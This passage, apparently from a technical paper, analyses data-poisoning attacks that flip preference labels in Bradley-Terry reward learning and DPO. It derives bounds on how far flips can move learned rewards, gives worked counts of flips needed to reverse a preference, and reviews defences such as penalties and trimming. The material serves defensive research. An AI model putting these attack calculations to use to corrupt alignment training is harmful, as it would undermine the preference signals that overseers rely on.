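The inequality also applies when training stops before the exact minimum, as it does in practice. If the gradient has length $\delta$ at that point, the weights are within $\delta/\lambda$ of the minimum. Yang and colleagues use the same fact from the attacker's side. An attacker who picks flips that make the gradient small at some target can be sure that training will end near that target.

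How loose is the bound? The logistic function is never steeper than $1/4$, so the comparisons add at most $B^2/4$ to the curvature in any direction. Running the argument the other way then gives a lower limit as well:

$$\frac{\lVert s \rVert}{\lambda + B^2/4} \;\le\; \lVert \Delta \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert s \rVert}{\lambda}.$$

With $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the bound is at most 25% too high. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it could be 26 times too high, because most of the resistance to the attack may then come from honest comparisons, which the bound leaves out. Yang and colleagues include this resistance by dividing by $\mu + \lambda$, where $\mu$ is the curvature of the data loss, but $\mu$ varies with the dataset and can be close to zero.

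An attacker can nearly reach the upper limit where the data are sparse. Suppose that only 10 of 100,000 comparisons concern restaurant advice, that they all have the same feature difference of length 1, and that this direction is orthogonal to every other comparison. All ten annotators prefer the honest recommendation. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the estimated reward gap in its favour is 0.049. An attacker who flips all ten labels, or 0.01% of the dataset, changes the gap to −0.049 and so reverses the reward for all restaurant advice. The gap moves by 0.098, just under the bound of 0.1 for ten flips.

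### When every label is hostile

The penalty also gives a limit that needs no budget at all. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero and rearranging gives

$$\lambda\,(\hat\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1-\sigma(\hat\theta^\top v_i)\big)\, v_i .$$

The right-hand side is an average of vectors that are each shorter than $B$. If the features have limited length, the estimate therefore stays within $B/\lambda$ of the reference, even if an attacker wrote the entire dataset. A larger dataset does not loosen this limit. When the reference is zero, the limit halves to $B/(2\lambda)$, because at $\theta = 0$ the gradient of every comparison is half its feature difference.

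The reward gap between two responses, $\theta^\top v$, is the quantity that matters in practice. If $v$ has length at most $B$, flipping a share $\epsilon$ of the labels can change the gap by at most $\epsilon B^2/\lambda$. This bound can be very large. In the main experiments of the defence paper by Yang and colleagues, the attacker flips 30% of the labels, $\lambda$ is 0.001 and $\beta$ is 1. Their theory allows features of length up to 1, so feature differences can have length up to 2 and the bound is 1,200 points. A gap of only five points corresponds to a 99% preference. A penalty this weak may still help in an experiment, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about its effect.

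In DPO, a flip shifts the gradient by $\beta v$, where $\beta$ is the KL temperature, so the policy's weights move by at most $\epsilon\beta B/\lambda$. The weights of the implicit reward, $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$, therefore move by at most $\epsilon\beta^2 B/\lambda$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is a hundredth of the limit for a direct reward fit with the same $\lambda$.

### Replaced and added comparisons

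An attacker who can rewrite whole records can move the estimate by at most $2\epsilon B/\lambda$. Replacing a comparison removes one gradient and adds another, and each can be almost as long as $B$. Flipping a label can't involve two gradients that long, because a gradient is that long only when the current estimate gives its label a low probability, and if the original label has a low probability, the reversed one has a high probability. With a replacement, the attacker can remove an honest record whose label has a low probability and insert a false one whose label is just as improbable and whose gradient points the opposite way. Chaudhuri and colleagues obtain the same factor of 2, showing that with features of length at most 1, replacing one record out of $n$ moves their classifier by at most $2/(n\lambda)$.

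The factor of two also applies to added comparisons when the loss is an average. If an attacker adds $m$ comparisons to $n$ honest ones, the new comparisons contribute their own gradients and also reduce the combined weight of the honest comparisons from 1 to $n/(n+m)$. The limit is $2\epsilon B/\lambda$ with $\epsilon = m/(n+m)$. If the loss is a sum, the honest comparisons keep their full weight and the factor of two disappears.

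### The theorem for graded answers

Fageot and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for generalised Bradley-Terry models, a wider family in which an annotator may report how much better one option is. The answer is a number $r$, positive if it favours one option and negative if it favours the other. The designer specifies only a root law $f$, the distribution of answers expected when two options are equally good. If the options' scores differ by $\theta_{ab}$, the probability of answer $r$ is proportional to $f(r)\,e^{r\theta_{ab}}$. A root law that puts half its weight on $+1$ and half on $-1$ gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with scores on half the usual scale.

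Each option has its own score, with an independent Gaussian prior centred on zero and with variance $s^2$. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest answer the scale permits, and let $K$ count the comparisons that someone adds, removes or alters. The theorem states that the whole list of scores moves by at most

$$4\sqrt{2}\; r_{\max}\, s^2 K .$$

The proof follows the argument above. A comparison involves only two scores, and editing it changes the slope in each by at most $2r_{\max}$, so the gradient shifts by at most $2\sqrt2\,r_{\max}$. The loss is a sum, and the prior makes it strongly convex with constant $1/s^2$, so the minimizer moves by at most $s^2$ times that shift, or $2\sqrt2\,r_{\max}s^2$ per edit. The published constant is twice as large because the proof uses a weaker form of the strong-convexity inequality than necessary.

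The video recommendation platform Tournesol uses this model. Its contributors compare videos to decide which ones the platform should recommend more often, choosing among 21 grades between −1 and 1, so $r_{\max} = 1$. With a prior variance of 1, altering a single comparison could move the scores by at most 5.7 with the published constant, or 2.8 with the tighter one. Fageot and colleagues were concerned about accidents as much as attacks, since misclicks are very common online.

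The constant must grow without limit as the prior widens, because without a penalty a single flipped label can change the estimate by an infinite amount. Suppose one response beats another in all 100 comparisons. With no penalty, the estimated gap is infinite, and flipping one label reduces it to $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. With a reference of zero and an averaged penalty of only 0.01, the same flip reduces the gap from 3.36 to 3.14.

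The theorem also requires a largest possible answer, so a designer who wants this protection has to limit the rating slider at both ends. If the root law is Gaussian, annotators can report any number, and the estimated scores are linear in the answers. Suppose ten options have all been compared with each other, and both the prior and the root law have variance 1. Each score is then the sum of that option's answers divided by 11, so one comparison reported as 110 moves the two scores involved by 10 points each, and one reported as 1,100 moves them by 100. The penalty still makes the loss strongly convex, but the first half of the argument fails because nothing limits how far one record can shift the gradient. Fageot and colleagues prove that a model with Poisson answers, which may be any whole number, fails as well. In that model the estimate grows only with the logarithm of the answer, but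 it is still unbounded.

The 2024 theorem treats every option separately, which would be useless for a language model that can produce endless new responses. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) extends it to scores that are linear in features, and to datasets that mix comparisons with ratings of single items. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the model also learns. Each edit then moves the weights by at most $4 s^2 r_{\max} X$, where $r_{\max}$ now covers ratings too and $X$ is the length of the longest feature vector, or 1 if that is greater. This proof uses the tighter inequality. If the prior variance differs between directions, the largest variance sets the bound, so a small variance in nine directions doesn't tighten the bound if the tenth has a large one.

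### A fixed penalty on a growing dataset

Both of these theorems sum the loss over comparisons, which changes what the guarantee means as data accumulate. Write $\Lambda$ for the strength of the penalty in the summed convention. It equals $n\lambda$, so the bound for $K$ flips becomes

$$\frac{KB}{\Lambda} = \frac{\epsilon\, n B}{\Lambda}.$$

If $\Lambda$ stays fixed, the limit depends on the number of false labels, not the size of the dataset. That is enough against an attacker with a fixed number of accounts. Against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the labels, the limit grows in proportion to $n$ and soon excludes nothing. The limit for entirely hostile data grows too. In the models that Fageot and colleagues studied in 2024, an option compared with $m$ others can reach a score of at most $2m\,r_{\max}s^2$, so each further comparison raises the limit.

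Consider an example with $\Lambda = 100$, a single reward difference with $B = 1$, a reference of zero and a true preference rate of 80%. With 1,000 comparisons, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and flipping 10% of the labels moves the estimate by 0.31, while the bound is 1. With 100,000 comparisons, $\lambda$ falls to 0.001. Flipping 10% of the labels then moves the estimate by 0.53, almost as far as with no penalty, and the bound rises to 100. If the attacker can flip only 100 labels in the larger dataset, the bound is still 1, but the estimate moves by 0.006 because the honest comparisons limit the shift much more than the penalty does.

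Statisticians often want a penalty whose influence decreases as $n$ grows. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling* (2023), which uses the same bound for private logistic regression, mentions the option of such a penalty, $\lambda/n$. But to protect against a fixed share of hostile labels, $\Lambda$ has to grow in proportion to $n$.

### One reward difference, and which way it points

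An example with a single reward difference shows how the bound affects a ranking. People prefer the better of two responses 80% of the time, and the reference difference is zero, which treats the two as equal. One attacker flips 10% of all labels, choosing only those that favor the better response, and the recorded rate falls to 70%. A stronger attacker flips 40% in the same way, and the rate falls to 40%. The estimated reward difference $\theta$ solves $\sigma(\theta) + \lambda\theta = p$, where $p$ is the recorded rate.

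| Penalty $\lambda$ | Clean estimate | After 10% flipped | Movement | Bound | After 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.847 | 0.539 | none | −0.405 |
| 0.1 | 0.897 | 0.583 | 0.314 | 1 | −0.287 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.1 | −0.080 |

The strong penalty cuts the movement from 0.539 to 0.080, close to the guaranteed limit of 0.1. But the improvement is slight relative to the clean estimate. The weaker attack removes 39% of the estimated gap without a penalty, 35% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 33% at $\lambda = 1$. A penalty toward a neutral reference shrinks the honest signal almost as much as it shrinks the damage. If the designer later lowers the KL temperature so that the smaller reward affects behaviour as strongly as before, most of the damage returns.

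Under the stronger attack, the estimate changes sign at every penalty in the table. At $\lambda = 1$ it moves by 0.320, which is within the bound of 0.4, but the worse response still scores higher. No choice of $\lambda$ can prevent this, because the penalty's slope is zero at $\theta = 0$. The slope of the whole objective there is $1/2 - p$, so the minimum is positive only if the recorded rate $p$ is above one half. With or without a penalty, the attacker needs to flip just over 30% of the labels to reverse the order. A system that returns the highest-scoring response would then return the worse one, however small the error in the score.

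A reference that favours the better response protects the ranking. With $\theta_{\text{ref}} = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is still 0.73 after 40% of the labels have been flipped. This protection comes from the designer's prior knowledge, and the penalty preserves a mistaken belief just as well. With $\theta_{\text{ref}} = -1$ and the same penalty, the estimate from clean data is −0.56, so the ranking is wrong even without manipulation.

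Rankings are most fragile where scores are close, because a very small change in the scores can reorder them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. Any attacker in that setting can only remove votes, not flip their labels, but removing a handful can be enough to change the order at the top.

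## What the penalty costs, and how strong it should be

Doubling the penalty halves the influence bound, so the strongest possible penalty would minimize that bound. But it would also keep the estimate at the reference, and the preference data would have no effect. The fidelity error, which remains even when every label is honest, is the reason to use a weaker penalty.

### What the penalty loses on clean data

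Suppose that the dataset is clean and large enough for the data loss to have its minimum at the true weights $\theta^*$. Let $R$ be the distance from $\theta^*$ to the reference, and let $\mu$ be the curvature of the data loss, meaning that the loss is $\mu$-strongly convex. At $\theta^*$ the data loss has no slope, so the only slope in the penalised objective comes from the penalty. Its gradient there is $\lambda(\theta^* - \theta_{\text{ref}})$, which has length $\lambda R$. The whole objective has curvature of at least $\mu + \lambda$, and the argument that limited the effect of a flip now limits the fidelity error:

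$$\lVert \hat\theta_{\text{clean}} - \theta^* \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lambda R}{\mu + \lambda}.$$

This is exact if the loss is quadratic and equally curved in every direction. The estimate is then a weighted average of the truth, with weight $\mu$, and the reference, with weight $\lambda$. When the penalty equals the curvature, the estimate is halfway between them.

The logistic loss is flattest where people agree most. If a share $p$ of people prefer the better of two responses, the curvature at the true gap is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at 90% agreement and 0.0099 at 99%. With a reference of zero and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty shrinks the gap from 2.20 to 1.24 at 90% agreement, and from 4.60 to 1.59 at 99%. A gap of 1.59 implies that only 83% of people prefer the better response. A reference of zero therefore shrinks near-unanimous preferences most, and a developer may care about those more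 than any others.

The penalty also keeps the estimate well short of the truth on rare topics, because $\mu$ averages over the whole dataset. If only 1% of the comparisons involve a given direction, and their feature differences have length 1, the curvature in that direction is at most 0.0025. Even a penalty of 0.001 then leaves at least about 29% of the distance to the truth uncovered.

### Adding the attack

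An attacker who flips labels tilts the objective by a vector whose length is at most some number $a$, and $a$ is at most $\epsilon B$. At $\theta^*$ the slope of the attacked objective is then at most $a + \lambda R$, so

$$\lVert \hat\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta^* \rVert \;\le\; \frac{a + \lambda R}{\mu + \lambda}.$$

Flips don't affect the denominator, because they tilt the objective without changing its curvature.

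In their October 2026 paper on defences, Yang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for DPO. It holds at every step of gradient descent, whereas the one above applies only to the final minimum. They also define $R$ differently, as the radius of a region around the reference in which they assume all training stays, on both clean and attacked data. If clean training reaches its solution, this radius is at least the distance from the reference to that solution, and it may be much larger.

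### Why the bound offers no compromise

One would expect a best value of $\lambda$ somewhere in the middle, strong enough to resist the attack and weak enough to learn. The bound has no such value. Its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{\mu R - a}{(\mu + \lambda)^2},$$

and the sign of this expression does not depend on $\lambda$. If $a < \mu R$, every increase in the penalty makes the bound worse, and the best choice is no penalty. If $a > \mu R$, every increase improves it, and the best choice is to ignore the data and use the reference.

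The bound is a weighted average of $a/\mu$, the furthest the attack could move the estimate, and $R$, the error of the reference. It equals $a/\mu$ with no penalty and $R$ with an infinite one, and no penalty in between can bring it below the smaller of the two. With $\mu = 0.2$, $R = 1$ and feature differences of length 1, the penalty that minimizes the bound switches from zero to infinite when the attacker can flip 20% of the labels.

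This result assumes the worst case, in which the attacker pushes the estimate from the truth toward the reference and beyond, so the attack and the penalty act in the same direction. If the attacker pushes away from the reference, they oppose each other. With a quadratic loss in one dimension, the error is then $|a - \lambda R|/(\mu+\lambda)$, and a penalty of $a/R$ cancels the attack completely. But a designer who relies on this risks a larger error if the attacker pushes toward the reference instead. With $a = 0.05$ and the same $\mu$ and $R$, a penalty of 0.05 would then raise the error from 0.25 to 0.40.

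### Where an intermediate penalty does make sense

Real datasets cover some directions well and others badly. For example, if two directions have curvatures of 0.2 and 0.01, with $a = 0.05$ and $R = 1$ in both, the data are a better guide than the reference in the first direction and a worse one in the second, but the same $\lambda$ applies to both.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Bound where $\mu = 0.2$ | Bound where $\mu = 0.01$ | Sum |
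|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 5.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 3.00 | 3.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 2.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.91 |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The sum is lowest near $\lambda = 0.2$. The location of the minimum depends on how we combine the two errors, and for straight-line distance it is about 0.33. The best single penalty beats the bare reference by only 9%. A designer who could set the penalty separately for each direction would use none in the first and an infinite one in the second, for a total of 1.25.

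Random error in honest data is another reason for a moderate penalty. In one direction, with a quadratic loss and $n$ honest comparisons, the unpenalised estimate has a variance of about $1/(n\mu)$. The expected squared error of the penalised estimate is

$$\frac{\mu/n + \lambda^2 R^2}{(\mu+\lambda)^2},$$

which is lowest at $\lambda = 1/(nR^2)$. The bias enters only as $\lambda^2$, so a small penalty reduces the noise at almost no cost. This is also the penalty that a Bayesian would choose with a prior variance of $R^2$.

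Fageot and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation in their first paper on generalised Bradley-Terry models. They drew true scores for 500 options from a Gaussian with variance 1 and compared each pair with probability 0.2, which gives about 25,000 graded comparisons, none of them manipulated. They fitted the scores with priors of different widths, and a weak penalty gave slightly smaller errors than no penalty. They conjecture that the best prior variance equals the variance of the true scores. The quadratic calculation gives the same answer if $R^2$ is the variance of the true scores around the reference.

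This argument for a penalty fails under even a small attack. With 1,000 comparisons, $\mu = 0.2$ and $R = 1$, the best penalty against noise alone is 0.001. If an attacker flips one label whose feature difference has length 1 and points in the worst direction, the best penalty falls to almost zero, and with two flips it is zero. Under attack, the bias is $a + \lambda R$, and its square contains the term $2a\lambda R$, so even a small penalty noticeably increases the squared bias.

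When the attack budget is uncertain, an intermediate penalty can again be the best choice. Suppose the chance of no attack is 90% and the chance of an attack with $a = 0.5$ is 10%, again with $\mu = 0.2$ and $R = 1$. The average of the bound still has no interior minimum, because the bound is linear in $a$ and its average therefore depends only on the average attack, 0.05. A designer who wants to give large errors more than proportional weight may prefer to average the square of the bound. That average is 0.625 without a penalty, 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1 with an infinite penalty, so the best choice here is $\lambda = 0.1$.

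### Trimming the comparisons that could do most harm

A penalty leaves the attack $a$ as it is and increases the denominator. Yang and colleagues also try to reduce $a$ itself. They give each comparison an impact score, $\beta \lVert v_i \rVert$, the size of the gradient shift that a flip would cause. Their method removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest, without trying to guess which labels are false. An attacker may still have flipped $K$ of the remaining $n - K$ comparisons, but none of those has a score above $\delta$, the highest score left. The surviving attack is therefore at most

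$$\frac{K\delta}{n-K}.$$

Trimming lowers the limit on the attack only if a minority of comparisons have much higher scores than the others. If all the scores equal 1 and $K$ is 30% of $n$, the limit rises from 0.30 to 0.43, because the same number of flips makes up a larger share of the trimmed dataset.

Dropping honest comparisons also shifts the gradient, and Yang and colleagues bound this shift by $K\delta/n$ plus the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $n$. Without trimming, the attacker could shift the gradient by at most that second term, so their computable bound on the total shift is never better than the bound without trimming. It is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that the gradients of the dropped comparisons all point the same way. If the dropped comparisons resemble the rest, the actual shift from dropping them is close to zero. Whether trimming helps therefore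 depends on the data and can't be determined from the theorem alone.

A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the $K$ highest-scoring ones less weight. Among these, the comparison with rank $j$ gets weight $e^{-(K+1-j)/\tau}$. The rule approaches ordinary trimming as $\tau$ gets very small and ordinary DPO as it gets very large. In the main experiment, $K$ is 48,000 and $\tau$ is 20,000, so the weights run from 0.09 for the highest score to almost 1 at the cutoff.

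### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested these defences on 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. They trained log-linear policies on 384 features from a small, frozen language model, with $\beta = 1$ and, where they used a penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$. They scored each policy by its KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, so a score of zero means no difference. They averaged the scores over 5,000 new prompts with 100 candidate responses each.

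Each attack flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%. One flipped labels at random, and another flipped the pairs with the highest impact scores. A third, targeted attack chose flips one by one so that their combined shift would cancel the gradient at a target set by the attacker, which would make training settle there. The target was the clean-data solution mirrored to the far side of the reference, so this attack pushes in the worst direction described above.

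| Defence | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
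| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The trimming methods had no effect in the first column, because the defender knew there was no attack and set $K$ to zero. The penalty of 0.001 was still active there and worsened the result by 0.069. When the defender wrongly prepared for 48,000 flips in clean data, trimming threw away 30% of the dataset but worsened the result by only 0.018, and soft trimming worsened it by 0.007.

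Trimming did best when the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, and adding the penalty raised its score from 0.018 to 0.080. But this attack is the best case for trimming, because the attacker corrupted exactly the pairs that the defender would delete. The remaining data were clean, so the score of 0.018 reflects only the harm done by deleting those pairs.

Under the targeted attack, by contrast, trimming alone did worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the false labels. The share of false labels fell from 30% to about 25%, but trimming also deleted 27,768 honest comparisons, many with high scores, that would have countered the attack. The penalty alone cut the score from 0.289 to 0.1296, and adding trimming lowered it further to 0.1176, so most of the protection came from the penalty.

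To test whether the impact score matters, Yang and colleagues also kept the penalty but deleted the same number of pairs at random. Random deletion was worse by 0.028 against the highest-impact attack and by 0.009 against the targeted one. With random flips or clean data, it was slightly better. Choosing which pairs to delete by impact therefore helps only if the attacker favours high-impact pairs.

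The correction for random noise scored best against random flips and worst against the targeted attack, where its policy was nearly four times as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO's. A defender who mistakes a targeted attack for random noise can therefore make the attack much more effective.

The distances between weights agree with the all-or-nothing rule. The attacker's target was 40.3 from the clean-data solution, and the reference was halfway between them, about 20 from each. Undefended DPO ended 30.7 from the clean-data solution, further than the reference, so the bound favours a very strong penalty. Trimming with a penalty ended 21.2 away and soft trimming with a penalty ended 21.5 away, so by this measure not training would have been better than either. Models with similar weights can still behave differently, so ranking them by divergence could give a different order.

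Results for Wasserstein DPO, which other researchers designed for shifts in who gives the preferences, support the same conclusion. As implemented here, it adds a term that grows with squared distance from the reference and is about ten times as strong near the reference as the penalty of 0.001. Its scores hardly change from one column to the next, as expected if the policy stays near the reference regardless of the labels. It had the lowest score under the targeted attack. However, the reference was good because Yang and colleagues had fitted it to the same 160,000 comparisons before flipping any.

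Another experiment varied the share of flipped labels, using 6,000 training pairs each from Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI ratings. The divergence here covers only two responses per prompt, so the scores can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Defence | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | None | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.110 |
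| Stanford | Penalty | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| HH-RLHF | None | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| HH-RLHF | Penalty | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | Penalty | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

With a 5% attack budget, the penalty at least doubled the divergence on every dataset. Divergence was equal with and without the penalty at a budget of around 10% on two datasets, and between 10% and 20% on HH-RLHF. Adding trimming to the penalty changed these scores by at most 0.004. The smaller attacks were probably weaker than they could have been, because Yang and colleagues planned one attack for the 30% budget and used its first choices for the smaller budgets. At 5%, the attacker was therefore aiming for a target it could not come close to reaching. An attack planned for 5% might do more damage, and the penalty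 might then start to help at a smaller budget.

These experiments show when a penalty of 0.001 helps, but not whether 0.001 is a good value, because they used no other.

### Choosing the strength with clean data

The usual way to choose a penalty is to try several values and keep the one that works best on data held out from training. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker corrupts the training data but not the held-out set in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023). They trained classifiers to tell apart two kinds of image, such as the digits 0 and 8, and replaced up to 35% of the 5,000 training images with poisoned ones. The attacker knew the held-out images and the method for choosing the penalty.

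A strong fixed penalty limited the damage from an attack but caused extra errors when there was none. A penalty tuned on clean training data left the classifier very vulnerable. A penalty tuned on 500 or 1,000 trusted images while the attack was under way worked well both with and without an attack. The penalty chosen this way rose with the share of bad data and then levelled off. A larger trusted set did not always help, since the attacker could use it to plan a better attack.

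### Choosing it without clean data

A designer with no trusted comparisons might hold out part of the suspect data. This can work if the errors are random, because random flips pull a model's measured accuracy toward one half but never past it. At a 20% flip rate, true accuracies of 80% and 75% become 68% and 65%, so the better model stays ahead. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) uses similar results to justify tuning on a small noisy set. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that noisy held-out accuracy predicts clean accuracy on standard image datasets, including under some kinds of uneven noise.

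Selecting a model on noisy held-out labels works less well as the errors become more systematic. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) measures regret, the extra error from not picking the best candidate model. Regret was 0.0085 when all classes were equally noisy and 0.0168 when the noise depended on the class. In an example from *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), a classifier with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9% on noisy labels, and a worse classifier would have ranked above it.

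Choosing the penalty's strength by held-out loss can fail completely against an attacker. Suppose again that the better response wins 90% of honest comparisons and that flips reduce this to 70% throughout the dataset. The rate is also 70% in the held-out comparisons, so their loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, which is the unpenalised estimate under attack. Even with an excellent reference of 2, any positive penalty increases the held-out loss, so the designer would conclude that no penalty is needed. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out, cross-validation has the same defect, because every split contains bad data.

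Two refinements of cross-validation only partly avoid this. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) adds a term for how much the fitted model depends on individual data points. This term would favour stronger penalties, but the method sets its weight by another round of cross-validation, which would use the same suspect labels. *Stable and Robust Hyper-Parameter Selection Via Robust Information Sharing Cross-Validation* (2024) tests a robust variant on data in which the corrupted points lie at least twice as far from the centre as any honest one. Flipping a label doesn't create such an outlier, because it leaves the length of the feature difference unchanged.

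Another approach needs no held-out data. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, start with any estimator that takes an assumed level of corruption and guarantees an error bound if the true level is no higher. They run it at many assumed levels and choose the lowest level whose estimate is compatible with the estimates at all higher levels. Two estimates are compatible if the distance between them is no more than the sum of their error bounds. The chosen estimate's error is at most three times the bound for the true level. A slower version reduces the factor to two, and they prove that no rule can do better.

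When $\mu$ and $R$ are known but the budget is not, their rule applied to the combined bound tells the designer to keep the unpenalised estimate if it lies within $2R$ of the reference and otherwise to use the reference. The error is then at most three times the smaller of $a/\mu$ and $R$. A hard limit gives a better bound. If the designer minimises the data loss over all weights within $R$ of the reference, the error is at most the smaller of $a/\mu$ and $2R$, whatever the budget. The quadratic penalty can't match this with a single $\lambda$ fixed in advance.

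Both methods need a value for $R$. Jain and colleagues also show that their approach can fail when the designer knows neither the spread of the honest data nor the level of corruption. In their example, such a designer cannot tell a genuine cluster of unusual values from a planted one. Reward learning has the same difficulty. Suppose that the unpenalised estimate lies at distance $D$ from the reference. The data may be clean and the reference wrong by $D$, or the reference may be right and an attack may have moved the estimate by $D$. The dataset is identical in both cases, so any estimate is at least $D/2$ from the truth in one of them. The suspect data alone are therefore not enough for any procedure to choose $\lambda$ well.

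A designer can choose $\lambda$ by starting from a required guarantee. Suppose feature differences have length at most 1, and the guarantee is that an attacker who flips 1% of the labels cannot change any reward gap by more than one point. The influence bound on a gap is $\epsilon B^2/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.01$ is enough. The designer can then estimate the error this penalty introduces from the curvature, which flips do not change at any given weights. In a direction with $\mu = 0.2$, the learned weights fall short of the true ones by at most 5% of the distance between the reference and the truth. Where $\mu = 0.01$, the shortfall may be half that distance, and collecting more comparisons there would reduce it without weakening the guarantee.

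## How many labels an attacker must change

The influence bound limits how far a given number of flips can move the estimate. Rearranged, it gives the smallest number of flips that can move the estimate a given distance. To move the reward weights by a distance $D$, an attacker must flip at least

$$K \;\ge\; \frac{n\lambda D}{B}$$

labels. In DPO one flip shifts the gradient by $\beta v$, so moving the policy's weights by $D$ takes at least $n\lambda D/(\beta B)$ flips.

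This minimum counts only the resistance of the penalty. Honest comparisons resist too, and a bound for one particular target can include them.

### The cost of one target

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at policy weights $\theta^\dagger$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the penalised loss on clean data at that point. Training ends at $\theta^\dagger$ only if the altered loss has no slope there, so the flips must together shift the gradient by exactly $-g^\dagger$. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues sum the loss over comparisons and assume features of length at most 1. A feature difference then has length at most 2, one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and the attacker needs

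$$K \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}.$$

This bound is never weaker than the first one. The penalty alone gives the summed loss a curvature of $\Lambda = n\lambda$, so at a distance $D$ from the clean estimate the gradient has length at least $n\lambda D$.

For an attacker who accepts an approximate result, Yang and colleagues subtract a tolerance from $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$. The tolerance is the length of the gradient that remains at the target, not the distance from it, and training can end near the target even when this gradient is large. To rule out every attack that ends within a distance $\delta$ of the target, the defender has to subtract $\delta$ times the greatest curvature of the loss, which can be as high as $\Lambda + \beta^2 n$.

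### What the penalty adds

Written out, the gradient at the target is

$$g^\dagger = -\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1-\sigma(x_i)\big)\,v_i \;+\; \Lambda\,(\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}), \qquad x_i = \beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top v_i .$$

The sum is the gradient from the data, and the last term grows in proportion to the target's distance from the reference. The two cancel at the clean estimate, so reaching it requires no label changes. With a single weight, they have opposite signs when the target lies between the reference and the value fitted to the data without the penalty, and the same sign everywhere else. The penalty therefore helps an attacker who only wants to weaken a preference, and hinders one who wants to exaggerate it or push it past the reference.

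Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker. But the data's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so for a given target in implicit reward, the data's part of the bound does not depend on $\beta$. The penalty's part is still proportional to $\Lambda/\beta^2$.

The data can cancel the penalty only up to a certain distance. At the point where training ends, the whole gradient is zero. Taking its inner product with the displacement from the reference, whose length is $T$, gives

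$$\lambda T^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{x_i}{1+e^{x_i}} \;\le\; 0.278,$$

because $x/(1+e^x)$ never exceeds 0.278, its value at $x = 1.28$. No set of labels can take the policy's weights further than $\sqrt{0.278/\lambda}$ from the reference. At $\lambda = 0.001$ this limit is 16.7. The earlier limit for entirely hostile data, with $\beta = 1$ and $B = 2$, is 1,000.

### A worked case

This example uses 160,000 comparisons with $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1$, the values in the defence experiments of Yang and colleagues, so $\Lambda = 160$. Of these, 1,600 compare an honest answer with a promotional one, and the honest answer wins 1,440 times. Their shared feature difference has length 1 and is orthogonal to that of every other comparison, and the reference gives both answers the same reward. On clean data, the honest answer leads by 1.24 points. The table shows how many labels an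 attacker must flip to reduce that lead, rounded up.

| Target lead | Data's gradient | Penalty's gradient | Flips needed | Minimum from $g^\dagger$ | Minimum from the influence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −444 | +80 | 365 | 183 | 60 |
| 0 | −640 | 0 | 640 | 320 | 100 |
| −1 | −1,010 | −160 | 1,170 | 585 | 180 |
| −1.5 | −1,148 | −240 | 1,389 | 695 | 220 |
| −2 | −1,249 | −320 | impossible | 785 | 260 |

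Each flip here shifts the gradient by exactly 1, but the bound from $g^\dagger$ allows for feature differences of length 2, so it is half the number of flips the attacker actually needs. The penalty reduces the number needed by 80 at a target of 0.5 and increases it by 160 at a target of −1. The attacker cannot reach a lead of −2, because that would take 1,570 flips and there are only 1,440 honest wins to reverse.

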